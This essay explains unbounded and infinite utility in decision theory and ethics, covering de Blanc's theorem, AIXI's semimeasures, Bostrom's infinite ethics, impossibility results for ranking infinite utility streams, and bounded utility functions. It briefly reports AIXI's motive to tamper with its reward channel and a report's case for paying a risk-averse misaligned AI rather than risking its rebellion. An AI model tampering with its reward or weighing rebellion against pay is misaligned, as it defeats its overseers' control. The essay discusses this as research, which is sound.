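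In the comments on *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, a LessWrong post from 2011, one reader argued that this makes little difference because an agent knows the world only through its percepts. The agent can therefore give each sequence of percepts the average utility of the worlds that could have produced it. But those averages could themselves be infinite. The example of the simulated happy lives also does not depend on percepts, since the agent never sees the lives. It relies on what its author calls a "potentially weird metaphysical claim", that the universe runs on a machine with a separate workspace for calculations that are not part of the real world. De Blanc's theorem does not cover an agent that cares about the outside world, but such an agent may still face the same problem.

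### A failed counterexample

The LessWrong post itself tries to refute the 2007 theorem with a list of hypotheses whose probabilities shrink faster than their utilities grow:

| Hypothesis | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3/4 | 3/16 | 3/64 | 3/256 |
| Utility is less than | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Probability × utility is less than | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |

The list continues forever, so utility has no upper limit, but the expected utility of any action is less than 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 3.

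The arithmetic is correct, but de Blanc's first assumption doesn't let the agent choose its own list. One reader described a function that matches f₄ on every action the agent has tried and gives different outcomes on all the others. This function is computable and fits the data as well as f₄, so it must also have a probability above zero. The same is true of every other computable function that fits the data, including the ones de Blanc constructs. The post's author conceded the point and added a note that the counterexample fails.

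Another reader suggested dividing each hypothesis's probability by the utility it predicts. The agent would first have to calculate that utility, which isn't always possible because some programs never finish. The second assumption requires a lower limit that a program can always calculate, even for a program that doesn't describe a complete environment. A critic in the same discussion called this a "weird constraint" and thought it was easy to oversell the theorem. The critic is right that the result depends on this assumption, but AIXI's prior satisfies it, so the theorem still applies to AIXI.

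The failed counterexample still shows that unbounded utility can have finite expected values if the agent's beliefs are narrow enough. One participant asked whether the agent could give zero probability to hypotheses with nothing in their favour, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold at all times except on 21 October 2011. That would make the counterexample work. But an agent that learns by updating probabilities can never come to believe a hypothesis to which it initially gave zero probability.

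### Missing probability

AIXI's standard goal of maximising reward gives it a motive to interfere with the channel that delivers the reward, a problem unrelated to infinity. For this reason, *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) proposed replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, develop a more general version, in which utility can depend on the whole history of actions and percepts. They first had to decide how to handle AIXI's probabilities, which do not add up to 1.

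Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output at some point, and no algorithm can identify and remove all of them in advance. Suppose that after some history the mixture gives one possible percept a probability of 0.5 and the only other one 0.3. The missing 0.2 is the semimeasure loss. (A semimeasure is like a probability distribution, except that the probabilities of the possible continuations can add up to less than the probability of the history they continue.)

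*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which it receives no percepts and takes no actions. The paper proves that, for an agent maximising reward, death is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0. Adding the same constant to every reward, which normally makes no difference to an agent's behaviour, can therefore reverse it. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but seeks it if they lie between −1 and 0, because 0 is then the best reward available. AIXI, which has to learn about its environment, becomes more confident of surviving the longer it lives, whatever the true risk.

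Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance. A program that stops has simply failed to predict what comes next. The agent's beliefs then correspond to a whole set of probability distributions, one for each way of sharing out the missing probability among the possible continuations. To calculate expected utility from such beliefs, they use the Choquet integral, a tool from the theory of imprecise probability. When utility is never negative, its ordinary expected value equals the probability of reaching each level *b*, added up over all levels:

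∫ ν(*u* ≥ *b*) d*b*, from *b* = 0 to ∞

The Choquet integral applies the same formula to a semimeasure. Missing probability then counts towards a level only if every possible continuation reaches it. For bounded utility, the result is the lowest expected value among the distributions in the set, so the agent behaves as if all the missing probability went to the worst continuations.

If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation pays 0 forever, and both interpretations give the same answer. They can disagree in what Wyeth and Hutter call the "perilous" environment. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the agent receives the payment. With discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the values on the death interpretation are:

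- Always action 1: 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1
- Always action 2: 2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2/3

The agent therefore prefers the safe action. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the Choquet integral gives action 2 a higher value than 2/3, because 0 is not a possible reward in this environment. The worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1. The agent also has a 1/2 chance of an extra unit at the first step, a 1/4 chance at the second, and so on, which adds 1/3 after discounting. This brings the value of action 2 to 4/3 and reverses the ranking. The agent assumes the worst but doesn't consider that it might receive nothing, so it takes the action that would probably kill it under the other interpretation.

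In the informal account *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth finds the death interpretation strained. A program can stop after a simple history that has nothing to do with the agent's destruction, and AIXI could expect its hardware to be destroyed without expecting its percepts to end. Wyeth also sees no obvious philosophical reason to assume the worst. A third option, which goes back to Solomonoff, is to redistribute the missing probability among the programs that still make predictions.

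### Why continuous utility is bounded

Wyeth and Hutter's generalised AIXI requires a continuous utility function, which means that a long enough initial part of a history must determine its utility to any desired precision. Discounted rewards between 0 and 1 meet this condition. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, all the rewards after the first 20 steps together add less than a millionth to the utility.

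Without continuity, there may be no best policy even if utility is bounded. In one of their examples, the agent receives a reward only the first time it takes action 1, and the reward at step *t* is 1 − 1/*t*. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, as with Pollock's Ever-better wine.

Continuity also rules out unbounded utility here, because there are only finitely many possible actions and percepts. Suppose utility had no upper limit. Then at least one possible first step must leave it without an upper limit, since otherwise the highest of the limits after each first step would be a limit for every history. By the same reasoning, some second step after that one leaves utility without an upper limit, and so on for every later step. Following these steps forever gives an infinite history in which the final utility could still be arbitrarily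 large at every point. This contradicts continuity, which requires some finite beginning of the history to determine its utility to within one unit. The same argument rules out utility with no lower limit.

The utility function that counts the 1s before the first 0 is not continuous. The endless history 111… has a utility of zero, but after any number of 1s, the first 0 could still come late enough to make the utility as large as one likes. Wyeth and Hutter's proof that a best policy exists therefore does not cover this function. De Blanc's theorem implies that as long as the agent has seen only 1s, every policy has an infinite or undefined expected utility under it.

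Wyeth and Hutter's extension therefore does not avoid de Blanc's result. They do not analyse unbounded utility functions, except to note that the Choquet integral of a non-negative function can be infinite. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the work as an early conference paper and expects any use in AI safety to come much later.

The link between continuity and boundedness also requires a finite set of possible percepts, which de Blanc's 2009 theorem does not assume. If a percept could be any natural number, an agent's utility could be the next number it sees. That function is continuous and unbounded, and de Blanc's theorem applies to it.

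## Comparing worlds that contain infinite good and bad

De Blanc's agent runs into infinities because it does not know what the world is like, but an infinite universe causes trouble even for someone who knows exactly what it contains. In *Infinite Ethics*, which circulated in drafts from 2003, Bostrom (2011) argues that if the universe holds infinitely many happy and unhappy people, many popular moral theories imply that nothing anyone does makes the world better or worse.

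### Infinitarian paralysis

In the standard Big Bang model with the simplest shape of space, a flat or open universe is infinitely large at every moment and contains infinitely many planets. The data favoured a flat or open universe when Bostrom wrote. We can observe only a finite part of such a universe. If each planet has some fixed chance of producing intelligent life, then with probability 1 there will be infinitely many people. Infinitely many of them will be happy and infinitely many miserable.

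Suppose that the value of a world is the sum of the values of the lives in it, and that our world contains infinite good and infinite bad. A person can help or harm only finitely many others, so neither preventing a genocide nor committing one changes either total, and the net value, ∞ − ∞, is undefined in both cases. Bostrom calls this result infinitarian paralysis. It arises even if we are unsure whether the world is like this, because any probability above zero that it is makes the expected amounts of good and bad infinite whatever one does.

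Averaging instead of adding doesn't help, since finitely many changes do not change an average over infinitely many people. Theories that give extra weight to the worst off have the same problem. A theory that combines rights and special obligations with a duty to promote general welfare loses only that duty.

Someone who rejects Pascal's Wager can say that they do not value heaven infinitely. Bostrom points out that people who think a world's value is the sum of the values of its parts cannot give this reply. Their theory assigns infinite value to an infinite world, whatever they prefer.

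### Bostrom's repairs

One repair replaces the total value of a world with its value density. This is calculated by drawing a sphere around a point, subtracting the bad inside from the good, and dividing by the sphere's volume. If the result approaches the same number as the sphere grows, whatever the starting point, that number is the density. It is an ordinary number, so it can be multiplied by probabilities. But saving a million lives doesn't change the density of an infinite world, so the paralysis remains. Worlds that keep getting better in one direction have no density, and a large happy world has the same density as a small one, although it contains far more happiness.

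Bostrom considers a way to make the density of value relevant to individual choices. An infinite universe probably contains infinitely many exact copies of you, spread fairly evenly, who face the same choice and decide as you do. If they all save a drowning child, the density rises. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it indicates as well as by what it causes, would count all those rescues in favour of yours. A refinement that Bostrom discussed with Yudkowsky counts every instance of the same decision process instead of every copy of the person. Causal decision theorists will reject this reasoning, because your rescue does not cause the others.

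A second repair is to count only the changes one causes. Suppose you can raise one person's welfare by one unit in an endless line of alternately happy and unhappy people. The line's total welfare is undefined whether or not you help, but the change you cause is one unit. Nothing travels faster than light, and current cosmology suggests that we can affect only finitely many lives, so the changes we can cause seem finite.

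Bostrom's first objection is that under this approach people should do good even when doing so does not make the world better, which is awkward for anyone who thinks acts are right because they improve the world. His second, more serious objection is that our understanding of physics might be wrong. If there is any probability above zero that an act affects infinitely many lives, some for better and some for worse, its expected effect may be undefined. One could ignore effects beyond the reach of light, but would then have to keep ignoring them even after learning how to produce them.

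The extended decision rule exploits the possibility that the universe is finite. It has two steps:

1. For each act, take the probability that the world contains infinite good and only finite bad, and subtract the probability that it contains infinite bad and only finite good. Keep the acts for which this difference is largest.
2. If several acts remain, choose the one with the highest expected value on the assumption that the world is finite.

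The first step gives no weight to a world that contains infinite amounts of both good and bad. If feeding the hungry and committing genocide tie in that step, the second step correctly favours feeding the hungry.

But the first step always takes priority. If an act raises the chance of infinite good by a hundred-trillionth of a per cent, the rule requires it, even if it is certain to wipe out a million civilisations like ours. Bostrom calls this the fanaticism problem. It is worse than fanaticism about finite payoffs, because an infinite prize, unlike a finite one, is worth pursuing however unlikely it is.

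Defenders might say that for every strange scenario in which an act brings infinite good, there is an equally likely one in which it brings infinite harm. Bostrom replies that the probabilities would have to cancel exactly, as in the mugging. They depend on analogies, hunches and half-remembered authorities, so an exact balance would be extremely unlikely.

A better defence is that the infinite scenarios may still give us reason to act with ordinary decency. Perhaps the most likely way to get infinite good is for our descendants to learn to create infinitely many lives, and probably ending hunger makes that more likely and genocide makes it less likely. The rule would then recommend roughly what most people already believe is right, but for a peculiar reason. And if its first step did not settle the question, the wrongness of genocide would depend on a small remaining chance that the universe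 is finite.

One could also ignore every possibility that involves infinite value. Bostrom tests this rule with a realistic case in which a research council must fund one of two groups of physicists. The first group is studying a theory on which the universe is infinite, and the second a theory on which it is finite. The first group's proposal is slightly stronger, but a council that follows the rule must set aside the cases in which that group's theory is true, so it wrongly funds the second group.

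Bostrom concludes that every known fix for theories that add up good and bad has serious drawbacks, and he leaves open whether the theories are worth saving despite those drawbacks. Adding up benefits still works for an institution such as a health service, which has a finite number of patients and can give each only a finite benefit.

### Pareto against anonymity

Totals may be the wrong place to start. One could compare two worlds directly, using principles that seem obvious. Pareto says that a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Anonymity says that swapping which people have which welfare levels does not change how good a world is. In a finite population the two never conflict. In an infinite one they can:

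| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| World B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … |

World A is better for persons 3, 7, 11 and so on, and worse for nobody, so it is better by the Pareto principle. But each world has infinitely many 1s and 0s. We can match the first 1 in A with the first 1 in B, the second with the second, and so on, and do the same with the 0s, so each world is a rearrangement of the other. By anonymity, they are then equally good.

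According to *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2022), nearly everyone who works on the problem keeps Pareto and weakens anonymity. They usually replace it with finite anonymity, which allows swaps among only finitely many people. Turning B into A means moving infinitely many people, so finite anonymity does not apply to this pair.

Economists reached the same question when they tried to compare policies that affect an endless series of generations without discounting the welfare of later ones. Frank Ramsey had called such discounting "ethically indefensible" in 1928. In this setting, each world is a stream of utilities, one for each generation, and treating generations equally means finite anonymity.

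Zame (2007) recounts in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that Peter Diamond found the first obstacle in 1965: no complete and transitive ranking that satisfies Pareto and finite anonymity can be continuous. Some of its comparisons must change abruptly even when every generation's utility changes only slightly.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that such rankings nevertheless exist. He first counts one stream as better than another if some swap among finitely many generations makes it Pareto better. This satisfies both principles but leaves many pairs unranked. For example, no finite number of swaps makes either of 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … Pareto better than the other. He then applies a theorem of Edward Szpilrajn, which guarantees that any ranking of this kind can be extended to a complete one. The theorem does not specify how the extension ranks the remaining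 pairs.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no such ranking can assign each stream a real number, with higher numbers for better streams. To see why, let each generation stand for a different fraction between 0 and 1. For any real number *r* between 0 and 1, let stream X(*r*) give utility 1 to the generations whose fractions are below *r*, and 0 to the others. Let Y(*r*) be the same stream with one more generation raised from 0 to 1. Y(*r*) is Pareto better than X(*r*), so its number must be higher, leaving a gap between the two.

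Now take a larger real number *s*. X(*s*) raises infinitely many generations that X(*r*) leaves at 0. After at most one swap, X(*s*) is therefore Pareto better than Y(*r*), and the gap for *s* lies entirely above the gap for *r*. So every real number between 0 and 1 has a separate gap, and each gap contains a fraction that no other gap contains. This is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

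The result matters for choices under uncertainty. An agent that satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms has a real-valued utility for every outcome. If its outcomes include all these streams, it must violate Pareto or finite anonymity. A ranking without numbers can say that one world is better than another, but it can't say how large a chance of the better world would be worth giving up a middling one for. (Hyperreal totals are one attempt to supply the missing numbers.)

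### Rankings nobody can write down

Szpilrajn's theorem relies on the axiom of choice, which says that for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a function that picks one member from each, even if nobody can state a rule for picking. Zame proves that Svensson could not have avoided using this axiom. Suppose we draw two streams at random, with each generation's utility drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For any complete ranking that satisfies Pareto and finite anonymity, the set of pairs in which the first stream is at least as good as the second is non-measurable, meaning it has no well-defined probability.

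Robert Solovay had shown in 1970 that mathematicians who use only a weaker form of the axiom can't prove that non-measurable sets exist. The weaker form is enough for nearly all of economics and classical analysis, but not for proving that a ranking like Svensson's exists. Zame also shows that even with the full axiom, nobody can define a particular ranking by a formula and prove that it qualifies.

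Zame also claimed that any ranking satisfying finite anonymity must fail to put one stream strictly above the other in almost all pairs. Greinecker and Nielsen's correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* refutes this by adapting Svensson's argument to show that some complete rankings strictly order almost every pair. Zame's other theorems still stand. Good rankings therefore need not be full of ties, and the difficulty is that nobody can write them down.

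Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reaches a similar conclusion when every utility is 0 or 1. Lauwers takes an infinite set of dates and builds two streams from it. The first is good from the first date to the second, from the third to the fourth, and so on, and the second is good in the intervals between. The set of dates goes in box A if the ranking places the second stream above the first, and in box B otherwise.

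If we drop the first date, the second stream becomes the new first one, and the first stream, minus its opening good period, becomes the new second one. This moves a set from box A to box B. Lauwers shows that dropping other dates can move a set from box B to box A. So every infinite set of dates contains an infinite subset that belongs in the other box. Mathematicians call such a division "non-Ramsey", and Adrian Mathias proved that nobody can show one exists without a strong form of the axiom of choice. Hermann Weyl compared proofs of this kind to announcing that a treasure exists without saying where, and Lauwers adds that in this case nobody will ever find out where it is.

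A computer program is an explicit description, so nobody can program a complete ranking of all streams that satisfies both Pareto and finite anonymity. A programmer can give up one of these principles, leave some pairs unranked, or restrict the program to a limited family of streams. Restricting the family is sometimes enough. If every stream eventually repeats, the program can compare the averages of the repeating parts. If those are equal, it can subtract one stream from the other, keep a running total of the differences, and rank the pair by that total's long-run average. This method ranks every pair and satisfies both principles.

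No machine can correctly compare every pair of streams that a computer can generate. For any program, suppose a stream has a 1 at step *n* if the program stops at step *n*, and 0s everywhere else. Under Pareto, this stream is better than an endless row of 0s if the program ever stops, and the two are identical if it doesn't. A machine that could always compare these two streams correctly could tell whether any program will stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A designer must therefore decide what the machine should do when it cannot rank its options.

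### Summing outward

Partial rankings can still cover many useful cases. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan developed the most influential family of them in 1997. The simplest rule subtracts one world's values from the other's, person by person or place by place, and adds up the differences. If the first world's values are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, … and the second's are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …, the differences are −1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …, so the first world is better by 1. This rule avoids the simplest form of paralysis, because an act that affects finitely many people produces a finite sum.

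When infinitely many places differ, the sum may depend on the order of the terms, as with the Pasadena gamble. Vallentyne and Kagan suggested that places and times, unlike people, have a natural order. Suppose an immortal person could have welfare of 3, 2, 3, 2, … or 4, 0, 4, 0, … on successive days. After the third day, the running total for the first life is always higher. If the person has also existed forever in the past, there is no first day to count from, but the first life contains more welfare in any stretch of at least four days. The rule therefore starts with any bounded region and expands it, and a world is better if it is ahead in every sufficiently large region.

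Bostrom shows what this costs with a hotel that has infinitely many rooms, all occupied:

| Room | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … |
| After | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | … |

Summing outward ranks the second arrangement higher because two guests in three are happy instead of one in three. But the same guests could turn the first arrangement into the second just by changing rooms, so summing outward counts the hotel as better even though every guest is exactly as happy as before.

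A defender can accept this as another odd result of infinity, since moving people around never changes the total in a finite world. Wilkinson also denies that impartiality requires full anonymity. But most people who add up welfare do so because they think only welfare matters, and this rule also makes location matter.

Pivato and Fleurbaey's survey *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (2024) covers many related methods, including some that compare running totals, long-run averages or the positions of the worst off. Fewer authors have dealt with uncertainty. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius proposed in 2014 calculating the expected gain or loss at each place and then adding these up. Wilkinson's method adds up the differences within each possible outcome first and then takes the expectation.

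Swapping the order of these two steps can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and there are groups of 3, 9, 27, 81, … people. If the first heads comes on toss *n*, everyone in group *n* gains 1 unit and everyone in the next group loses 0.4.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Total loss | 3.6 | 10.8 | 32.4 |

Every possible outcome of the game makes the world worse, but everyone can expect to gain. Someone in the group of nine, for example, has a 1/2 chance of losing 0.4 and a 1/4 chance of gaining 1, an average gain of 0.05. Adding up each person's expected gain favours playing, but adding up the results of each outcome favours refusing. Wilkinson proved that, in an infinite world, no theory can favour both every gamble that improves everyone's expectations and every gamble that gives a better world however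 it turns out.

### People, places and incomparable worlds

Summing over places can also conflict with the interests of every person. In a case based on an example by the philosopher James Cain, infinitely many immortal people live in one of two worlds. In the first, everyone starts happy, and on day *n* person *n* becomes miserable forever. In the second, everyone starts miserable, and on day *n* person *n* becomes happy forever.

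On any given day, the first world has infinitely many happy people and finitely many miserable ones, so it looks better when the worlds are compared day by day. But every life in it contains finitely many happy days followed by endless misery. The second world is better for every person. Most people would surely choose to live in the second, which is a strong reason to apply Pareto to people instead of times or places.

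That choice has its own price. The philosopher Amanda Askell argued in a 2019 doctoral thesis that applying Pareto to people leaves many infinite worlds incomparable, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. We can see how the argument works with three infinite groups of people:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| World B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| World C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
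| World D | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Between A and B, one infinite set of people goes from 1 to 0 and another goes from 0 to 1, with nobody left over. The same is true between C and D. The two pairs differ only in who belongs to which set, so if A is at least as good as B, then C should be at least as good as D.

But B is Pareto better than C, because group 3 does better and nobody does worse. D is Pareto better than A for the same reason. If A were at least as good as B, then by transitivity A would be better than itself, because B is better than C, C is at least as good as D, and D is better than A. The same argument, dividing the people who do well in A instead of those who do well in B, shows that B can't be at least as good as A.

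The argument assumes much less than full anonymity. It requires that the ranking of two worlds stay the same when the people in both are given the same new identities, but not that rearranging one world leave its value unchanged. Letting locations matter can avoid the conclusion, since the two pairs of worlds might then differ in a relevant way, but this brings back the problem of the hotel. If locations don't matter, any choice that helps infinitely many people and harms infinitely many others may have no right answer.

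### How far the damage spreads

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks these results end the hope of a simple utilitarianism that answers every question, but are a problem for everyone else too. Anyone who thinks an infinite heaven is better than an infinite hell already has views about infinite worlds, and needs principles that fit them. Carlsmith sees two ways in which our own choices might have infinite effects. New physics might let people cause them, for example by creating universes. Or evidential decision theory might be right, in which case donating $5,000 to save one life is also evidence that infinitely many people like the donor are doing the same. Even a small probability of either would matter. Carlsmith tentatively advises helping civilisation become wiser and technologically mature, so that it is better placed to understand the problem and act on the answer.

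Tarsney and Wilkinson ask whether longtermism, roughly the view that the best thing to do depends mainly on effects on the far future, still holds if the universe is infinite. The standard argument for longtermism relies on adding up value, giving every life equal weight and maximising the expected total. An infinite universe raises problems for all three.

The starting point is a modest extension of Vallentyne and Kagan's rule. It compares each person's prospects under the two options, meaning the probabilities of each level of welfare. It then adds up the differences in expected welfare, and ranks the options only if the sum is the same in every order. Suppose that one option gives three people expected welfare of 2, 1 and 0, and another gives them 1, 0 and 1. Everyone else in an infinite population has an even chance of 0 or 1 either way. The first option is better because the three people's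 expected welfare totals 3 rather than 2. The choice might change what happens to the others, but not their prospects, so they add nothing to the sum.

This helps if random fluctuations will go on producing brains, and even whole galaxies, forever after the stars have died, as some versions of the leading cosmological model imply. Our acts could influence which brains and galaxies appear, through tiny changes in gravity. But nobody has any evidence about which of today's options would lead to happier lives there, so the prospects for those lives are the same whatever we do. If this is the only infinite part of the future that we can affect, the finite argument for longtermism still holds without changes.

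Other possibilities are harder to set aside. Our descendants might create new universes, or find a way to run infinitely many computations and simulate infinitely many minds. Preventing human extinction this century makes both a little more likely. If all those future people would have good lives, raising the chance that they exist from 50 to 51 per cent is an infinite improvement, which strengthens the case for longtermism.

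But the rule cannot rank the options if the new population would contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones. It also fails when an act changes the values that future people will live by. Suppose one set of institutions would give people welfare of 2, 6, 2, 6, … and another would give the same people 3, 4, 3, 4, …. The first has the higher average, but infinitely many people would be better off under the second. Summing welfare outward could rank the two if both kinds of people were evenly mixed through space. A theory that ignores location may have to treat the options as incomparable.

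Tarsney and Wilkinson are cautiously optimistic. They find the alternatives less plausible, including discounting the future, ignoring small probabilities and giving up impartial concern. They hope that the correct theory will leave few real choices unranked, but admit that nobody has found it yet. Current theories can mostly rank choices with no lasting effects, because these change the prospects of only finitely many people. They are least able to rank choices that might change an infinite future, which longtermists consider the most important.

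## Capping utility, discounting the future and restricting beliefs

To keep assigning a real number to every outcome, one can try to prevent infinite sums by capping utilities, giving later ones less weight, or excluding beliefs that lead to such sums.

### A cap on utility

A simple way to cap utility is to let *x* be the amount of some good, pick a positive number *k*, and set

U = 1 − e^(−*x*/*k*)

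Utility starts at 0 and rises towards 1 without reaching it, so more is always better. The number *k* determines how quickly the curve flattens. At *x* = *k*, utility is 63 per cent of the way to the cap, and at *x* = 3*k* it is 95 per cent.

Suppose *x* counts happy years, *k* is 1,000, and the St Petersburg prizes consist of happy years.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
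| Happy years | 2 | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 | 1,048,576 |
| Utility | 0.002 | 0.031 | 0.641 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Probability × utility | 0.00100 | 0.00098 | 0.00063 | 0.00003 | 0.000001 |

The early prizes each add about 0.001, as they would without a cap, but the later ones add almost nothing. The total is about 0.0101, so the gamble is about as good as getting 10 happy years for certain. If *k* were a million, it would be about as good as getting 20. Menger's trick of raising the prizes no longer works, because no prize has a utility above 1.

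The cap also lets Bostrom's Pascal keep his wallet. Pascal gave the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion of keeping any promise, and valued the wallet at one happy day. No promise can add more than 1 to his utility, so the expected gain is at most 10⁻¹⁶. With *k* at 1,000 years, losing a happy day would lower his utility by about 0.000003, so he can refuse however many days the mugger offers. But if *k* were above 27 trillion years, losing a day would lower his utility by less than 10⁻¹⁶, and a large enough promise would persuade him to hand over the wallet.

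Yudkowsky's original mugger made a threat, but the formula sets no lower limit on utility. When *x* is negative, utility falls exponentially, so a threat moves the agent even more than it would without the cap. The agent needs a lower limit as well, which we can get by using the same curve upside down for losses. But an agent near its lower limit hardly cares how much worse things get. In Kosonen's example, the agent chooses between two options whose outcomes depend on a fair coin. The first creates many unhappy lives on heads and gives one person a lollipop on tails. The second creates vastly more unhappy lives on heads and gives two people lollipops on tails. If the first option's unhappy lives already bring utility close enough to the lower limit, the agent chooses the second for the extra lollipop.

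Despite such cases, many decision theorists have concluded that unbounded utility is irrational, as *Evaluating the Infinite* notes. One reason is that the standard axioms require utility to be bounded once they cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Continuity, for instance, fails if any chance of a St Petersburg gamble is better than every finite good. Someone who wants unbounded utility can change the axioms instead. *Utility need not be bounded* revises Savage's axioms in a way that still permits every preference the originals permit.

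### What the cap costs

If the agent with *k* at 1,000 years is certain of 10,000 happy years, its utility is 0.99995. A 99.99 per cent chance of a longer life, however long, has an expected utility below 0.9999. The agent therefore shows the timidity seen in the devil's deals, refusing a trillion times as many years to avoid a one in 10,000 risk of getting none.

The risk need not be small for the cap to give odd advice. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin:

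| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁰ happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10⁸⁰ happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If *k* is 100 million years, the extra years in B add less than 10⁻⁴³ to utility and the extra second takes away about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the agent chooses A. You can find this choice wrong without holding strange views about tiny probabilities, because each side of the coin has a probability of one half.

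A simple example also illustrates Kosonen's result about gambles that are better for no one and worse for some. Let *x* be the total extra years in a population of a million, with *k* still at 1,000. Under the first plan, a coin decides which half of the population gets 10 extra years each. Under the second, a coin decides whether everybody gets 11 extra years or nobody does. Each person has a half chance of gaining years under either plan, so the second is better for everyone because it offers more years. But the first plan produces five million years for certain, with a utility of almost exactly 1, while the second has an expected utility of 0.5, so the capped agent picks the first. Some people would too, because they dread a disaster that hits everyone at once, but they would then be giving weight to something other than each person's expected gain.

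The theory does not specify *k*. A high enough value might avoid these problems by making the cap matter only in fantastic cases, but a low value changes choices between everyday sums. For example, an agent might choose between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. With *k* at $100, the certain $40 has a utility of 0.330 and the gamble 0.316, so the agent takes the $40. With *k* at $200, the utilities are 0.181 and 0.197, so the agent gambles.

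*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues for training AI systems to be cautious in this way and take the $40. A misaligned system with such preferences would rather have a good chance of a modest payment than a poor chance of a successful rebellion, so people could often pay it to cooperate. The report recommends constant absolute risk aversion, which the formula 1 − e^(−*x*/*k*) has. This risk aversion concerns resources for the AI itself, and the report does not offer the formula as a measure of how good a world is.

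### If the universe is already full of value

A cap on the value of the whole universe applies to everything in it, including any good on distant planets. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that such a cap would hardly restrain us. The universe is so large that all of humanity's efforts probably change its value by a tiny fraction. Over such a small range, a smooth value curve is nearly straight, so twice as many good lives would be about twice as valuable, and the long shots that the cap was supposed to exclude would look attractive again.

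Whether this is right depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose *k* is 10 billion lives, and the agent can either create 10 billion good lives for certain or take a 50% chance of creating a trillion.

| Utility function | Universe otherwise empty | Universe already has 10³⁰ good lives |
|---|---|---|
| *x*/(*x* + *k*) | Takes the sure thing | Takes the gamble |
| 1 − e^(−*x*/*k*) | Takes the sure thing | Takes the sure thing |

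Both functions approach 1. The first gets closer to a straight line as *x* grows, as Forethought's argument requires. The second keeps curving on the same scale, because a background of *w* lives multiplies the value of every possible gain by the same factor, e^(−*w*/*k*), and so doesn't change their ranking. Forethought's argument applies to the second function only if *k* is enormous, which is perhaps the natural choice for a cap on a whole universe.

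When the agent is unsure what the background is, the second function can make it fixate on unlikely possibilities, which the cap was meant to prevent. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was good, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. Suppose a good past would contain 20*k* more units of value than a bad one. Small benefits then matter about 485 million times less if the past was good than if it was bad. Even if the conspiracy theory has only a one in a million chance of being true, helping one person if it is true takes priority over giving the same help to 400 people if it is false.

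In an infinite universe, the cap fails to prevent infinitarian paralysis. If the total good is infinite and the bad finite, utility is 1 whatever anyone does. If both are infinite, *x* is undefined and so is U.

An agent could instead cap only the difference it makes, or the difference humanity makes, and ignore the rest of the universe. Forethought points out that this violates stochastic dominance, since the agent may turn down an option that gives the universe a better chance of reaching every level of value. The agent must also decide whether to subtract the bad from the good before or after applying the cap. For example, suppose *k* is 2 units, one outcome has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another has 5 units of good and none of bad. Subtracting first gives the mixed outcome a utility of 0.99 and the purely good one 0.92. Capping the good and the bad separately lowers the mixed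 outcome to 0.60 and leaves the purely good one at 0.92.

Forethought is uncomfortable with both methods. Under the first, a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of equally weighty happiness cancel out, and adding one happy solar system can make this future nearly ideal. Under the second, one solar system's worth of misery can remove more than half of the achievable value from a civilisation that fills the reachable universe with happiness.

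### Discounting the future

Discounting leaves the utility of each moment alone and gives later moments less weight. With a constant discount factor β between 0 and 1, the value of a stream of utilities is

V = u₀ + βu₁ + β²u₂ + β³u₃ + …

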